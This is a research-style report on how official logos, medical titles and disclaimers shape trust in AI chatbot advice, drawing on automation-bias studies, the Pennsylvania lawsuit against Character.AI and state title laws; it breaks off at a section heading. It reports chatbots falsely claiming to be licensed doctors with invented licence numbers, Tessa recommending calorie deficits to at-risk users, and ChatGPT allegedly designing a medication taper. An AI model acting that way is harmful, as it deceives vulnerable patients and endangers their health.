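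Doctors offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores are averages across six cases, but the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three, so the loss on those three may have been about twice as large. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

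The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. But its results make it seem unlikely that members of the public, with no medical or AI training, would reliably catch similar errors. Explanations may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in another randomised study, by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

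In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer and decided whether to change their own. Doctors who had answered wrongly switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right. Doctors who had answered correctly kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong, so they gave up a correct answer in about a third of these cases.

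Overall, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, so the advice did more good than harm unless the harm from each new error was more than about 4.8 times the benefit of each correction. This is the same calculation as in the invented example, with advice in place of a logo.

AI advice can also cause more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. They relied on the AI much less often than the dermatologists did, switching to its side of a clinical threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of those switches, 38 were from right to wrong and 29 were from wrong to right.

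A low rate of automation bias can also be misleading if the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that wrong AI predictions misled pathologists in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so its errors misled them in about a tenth of the cases where they could have. That is less reassuring than 0.2%, but still reassuring compared with the mammogram experiment. A study of an official chatbot could report a similarly low rate just because most of the chatbot's answers were right.

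### Learning from mistakes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether people notice over time if a chatbot is unreliable, whatever its name. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

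When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant with a good record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the good one 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, because they could not tell from the conversations alone which assistant was reliable. Arguing for the correct answer made an assistant more persuasive only with people who had been very confident in their first answer.

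This makes first impressions, which a trusted name presumably improves, more important. It also makes them slow to correct, because users of official chatbots seldom get prompt feedback. Someone who leaves the gain on a house off their tax return may not hear from HMRC for a long time, if at all. Meanwhile, every answer that seems fine may strengthen their trust. Jones and colleagues found that people's reliance was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

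### The same wrong advice under different labels

The experiments on automation bias compared right with wrong advice, but most kept the stated source the same. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) varied both the accuracy of the advice and its stated source. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 other doctors eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, two of which were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

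Radiologists' diagnoses were about 40% more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors' were about 38% more accurate. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, compared with 42% of the other doctors. The stated source made no detectable difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but they still followed it.

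Attributing wrong advice to "an experienced radiologist", a respected source, did not make it more harmful, which is good evidence for the sceptics. A modest effect is still possible, because the label's effect on the less specialised doctors was not far from statistical significance (p = 0.081). The doctors could also examine each X-ray themselves, whereas a member of the public asking about tax has nothing comparable to examine and may depend more on the source.

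A label did affect accuracy in a follow-up study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). The 222 doctors received only correct advice, and overall they made more accurate diagnoses when it carried the AI label. The label may have made them readier to accept any advice, which would have hurt them on wrong advice, or it may have made them look more carefully, which might have helped with both correct and wrong advice. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it included no wrong advice. The experiments by Reis and colleagues and by Landrum and colleagues have the same limitation.

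In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a drug. Most participating doctors gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, however reliable they thought the AI was. If people follow an AI regardless of how reliable they think it is, a name that makes it seem more reliable may have little effect on whether they follow it.

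*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* similarly found that misleading claims about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the researchers attributed the claims to a human or to an AI. The paper suggests that this may depend on the topic, and that sources may matter more when people have to decide between conflicting information. A government logo might therefore have little effect when someone reads a single answer but a large effect when a government chatbot's answer conflicts with ChatGPT's.

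### Bad arguments with a human label

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a source label can make people worse at telling sound arguments from fallacious ones. In January 2026, the researchers gave 505 US adults a short introduction to logical fallacies, then showed them 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels, and rated how logically accurate each comment was.

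| Label | Logical accuracy of fallacious comments (1 to 5) | Trust in the commenter (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

As the carelessness view predicts, the human label raised ratings of bad arguments by almost a full point but made no detectable difference to ratings of sound ones, which averaged 3.84. Without a label, participants rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones. When they thought a human had written both, the gap was only about half a point. They were just as confident in their judgments under either human-led label as under the AI ones. They also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they examined the comments less carefully.

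The label named a kind of author rather than an institution, so its effect is only indirect evidence about logos. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by an AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas refined by a person. Only the first label made bad arguments more convincing. A GOV.UK Chat user who believes that officials wrote the answer and the AI only summarised it might respond as participants did to that label. A user who understands that a model composed the answer might respond as participants did to the AI labels, which had little effect.

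Shekar and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their study, the doctor's label detectably raised trust in accurate answers but not in inaccurate ones. Nahar and colleagues' finding is more reliable, because about 100 people saw each label and each person judged 16 fallacious comments. But Nahar and colleagues' task was quite different. A fallacy is visible in the text, so careful readers can find one that hurried readers will miss. A false statement about medicine or tax often looks exactly like a true one, so reading it more slowly may not help.

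A trusted name could therefore cause different kinds of harm depending on the error. In the heating-payment answer, the advice to check total income was a clue that a careful reader could have noticed, so a logo that encouraged skimming would make that error more harmful. The answer about the sister contained no such clue. Most readers would probably have trusted it as much as the chatbot's other answers, so a logo would matter mainly by making them accept more answers in general or by discouraging them from opening the link.

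### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this by asking volunteers to use a chatbot to complete a tax return for a fictional person. All the volunteers would see the same answers, AI label, links and warnings, but half would also see the GOV.UK name and crown, while the rest would see no institution's name.

Each question would need a right and a wrong answer of similar length and fluency, and researchers would randomly assign volunteers to see one or the other. The wrong answers should resemble errors that real chatbots make, including some that fit common sense, such as the one about the sister, and some that a careful reader could catch. The questions should also cover both easy and hard subjects. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people check AI answers on different kinds of content.

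Half of the comments in Nahar and colleagues' study were fallacious, and people who see that many errors may become unusually suspicious. One wrong answer in ten would be more realistic for a good official chatbot, but the experiment would then need many more volunteers to collect enough reactions to wrong answers. Researchers should wait until the end to tell volunteers which answers were wrong, because feedback changes how much people rely on an assistant.

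The main measure should be whether volunteers enter the chatbot's answer on the form, and they should be paid for each correct entry so that mistakes cost them money. Researchers should also record whether volunteers open the source links, how long they spend on each answer and whether they revise their entries. Researchers could then see whether a name stops people from checking or leads them to trust an answer they have checked. Volunteers should also estimate the chance that each answer is right, since ratings and behaviour can diverge, as they did among the radiologists. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels likewise changed people's opinions of a chatbot more than they changed its effect on them.

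Such an experiment would have to be large. If volunteers accepted 50% of wrong answers without the logo and 55% with it, researchers would need about 1,560 independent judgments of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each volunteer judged several answers. Shekar and colleagues had roughly 100 for each label. Testing whether the logo affects right and wrong answers differently would take about twice as many judgments in each of the four conditions (right or wrong answers, with or without the logo).

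If the crown logo raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, GDS could work out where the logo does more good than harm from the chatbot's accuracy on each subject and how much harm a mistake would do. But if it raised acceptance of only the wrong answers, as the human label did with bad arguments, it would do net harm unless the chatbot were 100% accurate.

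## Does it matter whether the medical authority is real?

Researchers invented most of the doctors and nurses in the labelling experiments. Outside the laboratory, AI answers appear under medical names that range from fictional characters to practising physicians. The four main arrangements differ in what they lead readers to believe and in how much checking they involve.

| What the reader sees | What the reader may believe | Who checked the answer |
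|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that claims to be a licensed clinician | A qualified person is answering, and a medical board can discipline them for bad advice | Nobody |
| An AI product with a medical name, such as "AI doctor" | The software has medical training or has passed medical tests | Usually nobody, though its maker may have tested the system |
| A chatbot offered by a real health body | The health body stands behind what the chatbot says | Usually nobody, though the health body may have tested the system or approved a script |
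| AI text sent under a real clinician's name | The clinician wrote the message | The clinician, if they read the draft carefully |

Someone who overrates an "AI doctor" still knows they are using software, but someone who takes a chatbot for a psychiatrist also believes that a person has thought about their case and could lose a licence for handling it badly. Regulators have so far concentrated on the second mistake.

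### Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters that other users created. It has more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters, some of which present themselves as health professionals. Pennsylvania sued the company on 1 May 2026 over a character called Emilie.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how one of its investigators opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character named Emilie from the many results. Her description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

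The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It said it had studied at Imperial College London and practised for seven years. He then asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, and it said yes and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

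The state relies on its Medical Practice Act, which long predates chatbots. The act prohibits anyone without a licence from practising medicine or using a title such as "physician" to suggest that they are authorised to practise. The department argues that calling oneself a psychiatrist or giving a false licence number breaks this law. It doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. The petition asks the court to order the company to stop, but does not ask for damages. The Shapiro Administration announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued.

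Pennsylvania sued the company, not the user who created Emilie, so the court may have to decide whether a company is responsible for the claims of characters its users design, as Athni (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*. AP's *Pa. sues AI company over medical chatbots* (2026) also raises the question of whether software can practise medicine or only repeats material from the internet. The state's argument about titles may be easier to win, because the court could accept it without deciding whether Emilie's remarks about depression amounted to medical practice.

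Character Technologies would not discuss the lawsuit, but in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), it described its characters as fictional and "intended for entertainment and roleplaying". The company said every chat carries a prominent reminder that the character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. It also tells users not to rely on characters for professional advice.

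The case appears undecided as of early December 2026. Character Technologies had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy by October, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but US law generally lets governments keep enforcing health and safety rules, so Pennsylvania may be able to continue its case.

### The argument that everyone knows it is fiction

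Viewers know that an actor who plays a doctor on television is not practising medicine, and defenders of role-play chatbots can make a similar argument about Emilie. The line "You are her patient" gives the user a part to play, and a person who has picked a character from a list and read a notice about fiction has been told that the character isn't real.

Some evidence from other services supports this. White's *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (June 2026) reported that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi had all given false Pennsylvania licence numbers. But the Replika character at first said it couldn't give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, and a user who does that can hardly be deceived about where the medical persona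 came from.

Kindroid explained that its model invents a licence number just as it would invent a patient history, because the number fits the role. The model has no access to the medical board's register. This explanation is probably accurate, but the invented number is a problem because the model can give the same answer to someone who asks about a licence as part of the story and to someone who has started to wonder whether they can rely on the advice.

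Asking an AI therapy character for its credentials can leave a cautious person more misled than someone who doesn't ask, even though asking is normally a sensible precaution. In 2025, a reporter for 404 Media asked a therapy character on Meta's AI Studio about its credentials. It listed a doctorate, a board certification and a licence number, then offered to explain how to verify the number with the licensing authorities. Anyone who checked the number should have discovered the deception, but the offer itself is reassuring, and many people would probably not have checked.

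Users also don't have to create these characters themselves. The Talkie character "Dr. Jenna", which gave its licence number as "12345", already had more than 37,000 "connectors" when White's colleagues at Spotlight PA found it. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed, so developers can evidently build a chatbot that discusses symptoms without inventing a licence.

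Nobody has shown how many users believe such claims. Pennsylvania's evidence comes from an investigator who knew he was talking to software, and the 45,500 interactions could include thousands of people enjoying a story. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that she wasn't convinced the disclaimers register with users, but this is her impression and not a measurement. Even if most users treat the claims as fiction, the problem could still be serious. If the user took the claim literally in only 1% of Emilie's interactions, that would be 455 interactions, and people who are depressed and looking for help may be more likely than others to take it literally.

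### What California and other states prohibit

The California Assembly passed AB 489, a bill on false medical titles, by 79 votes to 0. The governor approved it on 11 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. California already barred people without a licence from calling themselves doctors or nurses. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), those existing rules explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that misrepresented themselves as medical providers, which left some doubt about software.

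The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends the existing rules on protected titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or functions. It also forbids any wording that implies a licensed "natural person" is providing the advice. The professional licensing boards enforce both prohibitions and can ask a court to stop a violation. Each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation, so a chatbot that repeats such a title in every conversation could quickly accumulate many violations.

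Emilie would seem to break both rules, and the law has no exception for fiction. An "AI nurse" is a harder case. The name probably complies with the second rule, because people can see from the word "AI" that no natural person is answering. Whether it complies with the first depends on which words the nursing laws protect.

The bill's author gave an example that fits the second rule better, saying in a statement in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) that people should be able to trust that a licensed human nurse staffs a "nurse advice" phone line or chat box. A chat box with that name is misleading even if the software behind it never claims a licence, because hospitals and insurers have run such lines with human nurses for decades.

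Other states have set different rules. Oregon's House Bill 2748, passed in 2025, bars any nonhuman entity from using the title "nurse", even as part of "AI nurse". Tennessee's SB 1580 forbids AI systems to represent themselves as licensed mental health professionals and treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice. Texas instead requires disclosure when AI is used in diagnosis or treatment.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The laws it counts as bans may be quite different in strength. Tennessee's SB 1580, as Athni describes it, restricts what a chatbot may call itself, so a company could comply by changing the chatbot's description without changing its conversations.

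There is no equivalent federal law. A bill in the House of Representatives, the CHATBOT Act, would prohibit AI systems from impersonating licensed professionals. In late 2025, the White House directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that the White House considers obstructive. Athni doesn't report any challenge to the laws on medical titles. They would be an awkward target because they mostly apply an old and popular rule to a new kind of product.

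### Products with medical names

A company can also use a medical name without pretending that a person is answering. Defenders of this practice would say that "AI doctor" describes what the software is for, as "spellchecker" does, and that nobody infers a medical degree from it. The finding that an "AI nurse" seemed no more credible than ChatGPT supports them, because a name that doesn't raise trust can't cause trust inflation.

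Doctronic markets its system as an AI doctor, but its terms state that the system is unlicensed, does not practise medicine and does not give medical advice. Those terms are hard to reconcile with the system's use in Utah, where the state partnered with Doctronic in January 2026 to automate routine prescription renewals.

Utah's medical licensing board objected that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical judgement, because the patient may have developed side effects or started another drug that makes the first one unsafe. The board recommended suspending the programme pending a review.

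A Utah patient has better reasons to trust Doctronic than its name, because the state chose the system and it can renew a real prescription. The board questioned whether software should decide on renewals without a clinician, and that concern would remain if the product were called a renewal assistant.

### When a real health body offers the chatbot

Two early chatbots show how much a real health organisation's name guaranteed. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, had designed Tessa around replies that experts wrote in advance, and had tested it in a randomised trial of 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. The women who used it became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than those on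 a waiting list. If a user trusted Tessa because of NEDA's name, there was good evidence to support that trust.

In May 2023, shortly before NEDA was due to close its human helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had recommended a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day and regular weighing. Doctors often give this advice to people who want to lose weight, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May.

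Cass, the company that operated the Tessa chatbot, had added generative AI to the scripted program, so Tessa could produce replies that no expert had written and the trial had not tested. The name on the screen stayed the same, and users had no way to know that the trial's evidence no longer applied. The charity said that it had not been consulted.

In April 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) launched S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health), a talking avatar. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer questions in eight languages about topics such as diet, smoking and stress. Bloomberg soon reported mistakes in its answers, including a claim that the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab was still in clinical trials, although American regulators had approved it in 2023.

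WHO staff would have known about the approval or could have looked it up within minutes, but the model's training data ended before it happened. People who trusted the avatar because of WHO's expertise were relying on knowledge the model did not have. WHO had described S.A.R.A.H. as a prototype and warned that its answers might be inaccurate.

Current models make far fewer errors of this kind, and they can search for recent information. The problem with Tessa is less likely to disappear as models improve, because it arose when the product was changed after experts had approved it. A health body that buys a chatbot needs a contract that prevents the seller from replacing the tested version without the health body's agreement.

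None of the laws on false titles would have applied to either chatbot. NEDA and WHO are real health organizations, and neither chatbot needed to claim a licence for people to believe it.

### AI drafts under a doctor's name

Many health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. The doctor can edit the draft, discard it or send it unchanged, and the patient receives a message from their own doctor. This is the strongest of the four forms of medical authority, because the patient knows the doctor and the doctor is accountable for the message.

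California requires health providers to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information, and to explain how to reach a human. The rule does not apply if a licensed professional has "read and reviewed" the message. This exemption makes sense if the review catches mistakes, so the value of a doctor's name on a message depends on how carefully the doctor read it.

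AI-drafted replies to patients do contain dangerous mistakes. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, had six cancer doctors assess GPT-4's replies to 100 simulated patient messages. The doctors judged that 58% of the drafts were fit to send unedited, but that 7.1% could cause severe harm if sent that way and one could lead to a death. When doctors edited the drafts, their final replies were closer in content to GPT-4's than to the replies they wrote unaided. They may have adopted GPT-4's assessment of the case along with its wording.

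*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) tested whether doctors would notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care doctors answered simulated messages with the help of 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Most of the doctors missed each error, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. The experiment was small, and doctors might take more care with real patients, or less, since they would be answering messages between appointments.

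California would not require any of those messages to disclose the use of AI, provided the doctor had read them. The patient would see a doctor's name and reasonably conclude that the doctor had thought about the question, but the doctor might have approved the answer without noticing what was wrong with it.

Telling patients that AI helped write a reply seems to make them only slightly less satisfied with it. Cavalier and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, had 1,455 members of an advisory panel at Duke University's health system read replies to patients' messages. Participants were more satisfied with AI-drafted replies than with human ones, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Telling them that AI was involved lowered their satisfaction by about a tenth of a point. More than three-quarters were satisfied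 regardless of who drafted the reply or what they were told about it.

A hospital that disclosed its use of AI could therefore expect patients to remain about as satisfied with their messages. But patients can be satisfied with a message without believing it, and Cavalier and colleagues did not test how patients responded to wrong answers. Disclosure might make a patient more willing to question an instruction that didn't match what the doctor had said in person. It might also have no effect, particularly if the hospital told patients that their doctor had checked the text.

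### What a ban on false titles would achieve

In the experiments, people found advice more credible from a human nurse than from an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, so a chatbot that passes as a human clinician gains trust it would not get if people knew it was AI. This suggests that bans should concentrate on false claims to be human.

Some of that extra trust in humans may rest on accuracy. Kraschnewski's own study, published in May 2026, found that common language models reached an accurate diagnosis about 76% of the time. She put their error rate at more than double the average physician's. Better models could close that gap, but they still would not have a licence that a board can withdraw or a professional duty to the patient. A patient who believes a model's false licence is real thinks the model has both.

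California's rule against implying that a licensed person is answering addresses this directly. It also burdens honest companies very little, because they can describe what their software does without claiming to employ a nurse. Oregon's wider ban on the title is harder to justify from the evidence, but regulators can enforce it without having to argue about what users understood. It would also stop a company from advertising its product as an "AI nurse" and then shrinking or omitting the "AI" on the screen.

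Banning chatbots from claiming medical titles would not prevent bad medical advice from those that claim none. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication and was effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The summary of the complaint mentions no false credentials. If the allegation is true, she followed detailed, confident medical instructions given under a software company's name.

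Existing title laws also don't cover a doctor who signs a flawed AI draft, because the doctor's licence is real. A hospital could tell patients when AI drafted a message and record how often its doctors change the drafts before sending them. If they almost never do, the hospital could plant a few errors in the drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, to check whether doctors are reading them.

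## Do warnings and disclaimers reduce misplaced trust?

Organisations that put their name on a chatbot usually warn people that it can make mistakes. For a warning to prevent a bad decision, people have to notice it, understand it and become more careful with wrong answers. Someone who asks GOV.UK Chat about giving a house to their sister might read and understand the warning but still act on a false answer because nothing in the answer looks wrong. Most studies examine only one of these steps, so they can reach different conclusions about whether a warning works.

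### How GOV.UK Chat's warning changed

GDS first put a short warning on the chatbot's start page. When that proved too weak in testing, its designers added a separate "before you start" page, which also proved too weak. GDS doesn't report whether people skipped these warnings or read them without taking them in.

By November 2024, the designers had moved the warning into the chat itself. When someone first opened the chatbot, messages appeared one at a time, with enough time to read each. They explained what hallucination is, how models use training data, and that a wrong answer can sound confident. The person then had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

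The Government Digital Service described these risks as common to all generative AI so that people would not think they were a fault in GOV.UK Chat. The description is accurate, and it counters the belief that the chatbot cannot make mistakes because it uses government information. But it may also lead people to treat the messages as the standard small print they have seen on other chatbots.

After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. GDS says this was much higher than in earlier tests, but it had also changed the question's wording, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new messages. The question was also fairly easy to answer correctly. The users who thought they would spot any error could say that the chatbot is sometimes wrong and still be overconfident about the answer they were reading.

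GDS also tried to warn people through the chatbot's appearance. It labelled the chatbot "experimental" and gave it an avatar, animations and an emoji in the welcome message, none of which people would expect on an ordinary GOV.UK page. The designers wanted to show that the product was new and more informal, while still protecting the GOV.UK brand. They avoided images of robots and magic because they thought these would obscure how the technology works.

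Some of these choices may have worked against each other. Users found the colour yellow friendly, and the crown logo, which GDS kept, made the tool seem trustworthy. The chatbot may therefore have looked different from GOV.UK but no less reliable. GDS later designed the version for its app to look more like the main brand.

The team has also cut the app's introduction to three messages, lead product manager Sam Dub wrote in March 2026 in reply to a reader of the Government Digital Service (GDS) blog. The messages cover what the chatbot is for, the need to double-check answers, and how GDS uses conversation data. People may be more likely to read a shorter introduction, but only one message now deals with errors. Dub did not say how many people understand the risk after reading it.

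### Canada's design rules

The Government of Canada wants its AI tools to look alike. Its *Guidance for the design of AI help applications on Canada.ca* is for departments that need a chatbot on a topic that AI Answers, the government's general service, can't yet cover. In a post explaining the rules, the government says its research on trust pointed to a consistent design, which helps people recognise a genuine service and know they are dealing with an AI.

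Several of the rules are meant to keep people from thinking a human is replying. Departments should not give their tools human names and should avoid words such as "chat" and "now", which may suggest a person answering in real time. The tool should open in a new browser window instead of a chat panel. Departments must also state that the tool is an AI, explain its limits and possible mistakes, and cite sources.

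The name "GOV.UK Chat" would itself break the rule on wording. The two governments seem worried about different misunderstandings. GDS wanted people to notice that an AI answer differs from an ordinary GOV.UK page, while Canada wants them to know that the service is official and automated. Canada's approach should make it harder for a fraudulent chatbot to pass as a government one, but it may also make AI answers look as well checked as the pages around them. Neither government appears to have tested whether its design makes people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

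### The sunscreen experiments

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer in an October 2023 experiment with 508 German adults. They asked participants to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then had them read a conversation between a user and an invented chatbot called ChatAI. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the disclaimer, which stated that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality.

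The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Both ratings were only about 0.1 standard deviations lower with the disclaimer. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing attitude to chatbots predicted their trust far better than the disclaimer did.

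In a question about what they had been told of the chatbot's data, 55% of participants answered incorrectly, so many had not taken in the disclaimer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the disclaimer had no significant effect even among those who answered correctly. The researchers suggest the disclaimer may have been too general, or the advice may have matched what people already believed.

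Everything the chatbot said about sunscreen was true, so the disclaimer's lack of effect was not necessarily a bad result. It also means the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer would have protected anyone from an error.

In February 2024, the researchers showed the same information to another 1,059 people, attributing it either to ChatAI or to a scientist, Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt. On seven-point scales, people rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 vs. 5.11) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 vs. 4.96). The gap in trustworthiness was about half a standard deviation, several times the effect of the disclaimer. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of a logo on an AI answer, but if that effect is anywhere near as large as the effect of a professor's name, a general disclaimer is unlikely to cancel it.

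In the second experiment, some people saw the text all at once, while others watched it unfold like a live chat, with signs that someone was typing. People found the source more objective and trustworthy when the text unfolded, whether it came from the chatbot or the scientist. GDS is considering a similar feature, which would show the start of an answer before the rest is ready, because users want faster replies. If the German finding carries over, people may trust GOV.UK Chat slightly more after that change, even if its answers are no more accurate.

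### Do people act differently after a warning?

Ratings don't show whether people make better decisions. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 fourth-year medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then received feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, arguing for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Half of them were meant to see a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The warning made no significant difference to whether students took the advice.

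The researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, however, so a student who switched was not clearly wrong. The trial is good evidence that a standard warning doesn't make people ignore an AI that disagrees with them, but weaker evidence about the warning's effect when the AI's advice is plainly wrong.

An experiment by Bo and colleagues, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, addresses this question more directly. Its 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated quantities in pictures, with help from a language model whose advice was sometimes wrong. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance in some versions of the task. But it generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some versions, people became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

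Warnings can also make people more sceptical of AI in general without protecting them from a particular false claim. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, a message about AI's weaknesses had this general effect but did not significantly reduce the influence of a specific piece of AI misinformation. The Behavioural Insights Team found that a statement of AI's limits did not reduce even people's general trust in AI. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025) ran three experiments with disclaimers on AI-written science texts in *Always Check Important Information!*, and Greussing and colleagues report that the disclaimers had no consistent effect.

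At least one result is more encouraging. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) studied voice assistants that gave medical information and found that people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. A spoken disclaimer is harder to skip than small print. People also had an obvious next step, calling a doctor, which didn't require them to work out what was wrong with the answer.

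### Short and detailed labels

A longer warning can explain more, but people may pay less attention to it. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 60 high school students in Henan, China, as they looked at social media posts. Some posts had replies from AI accounts, and others were news items with AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw short labels, and a third saw more detailed ones. On the news posts, the short label stated only that the image was AI-generated, while the detailed one added that the AI had learned from many images and included a request to "carefully discern".

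Students looked at the detailed label on the pictures for less time than at the short one. However, the researchers measured attention relative to each label's area, so the detailed label could have scored lower partly because it was larger. Students spent an average of 2.3 seconds on the whole post when it had the detailed label, compared with 2.8 with the short label and 2.5 with none. On the AI accounts, where students had to move the cursor over the label to see the details, those given the detailed version looked at the label for longer.

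The short label lowered trust in the news posts but raised trust in the AI accounts and made students more willing to talk to them. In interviews, some students described the label on these accounts as a sign of openness. The detailed label made students less willing to share the news posts but had no clear effect on trust in the AI accounts.

With only about 18 usable questionnaires per group and many comparisons, any one of these results could be due to chance. The labels disclosed that AI was involved, but they did not warn of mistakes apart from the request to be careful. Half of the news items were fake, but the study found no direct evidence that students responded differently to true and fake ones.

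Even so, the higher trust in labelled accounts suggests that openness about AI can reassure people as well as caution them. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) came across the same reaction in a survey of 52 people. One respondent said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. A few comments can't show how common this reaction is, but it could be a particular problem for official chatbots, since people already expect a government to be honest.

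Todkar's survey also shows why researchers shouldn't ask people how much a warning influenced them. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated a disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 on average, and those who had seen one averaged between 3.23 and 3.40, depending on where it appeared.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

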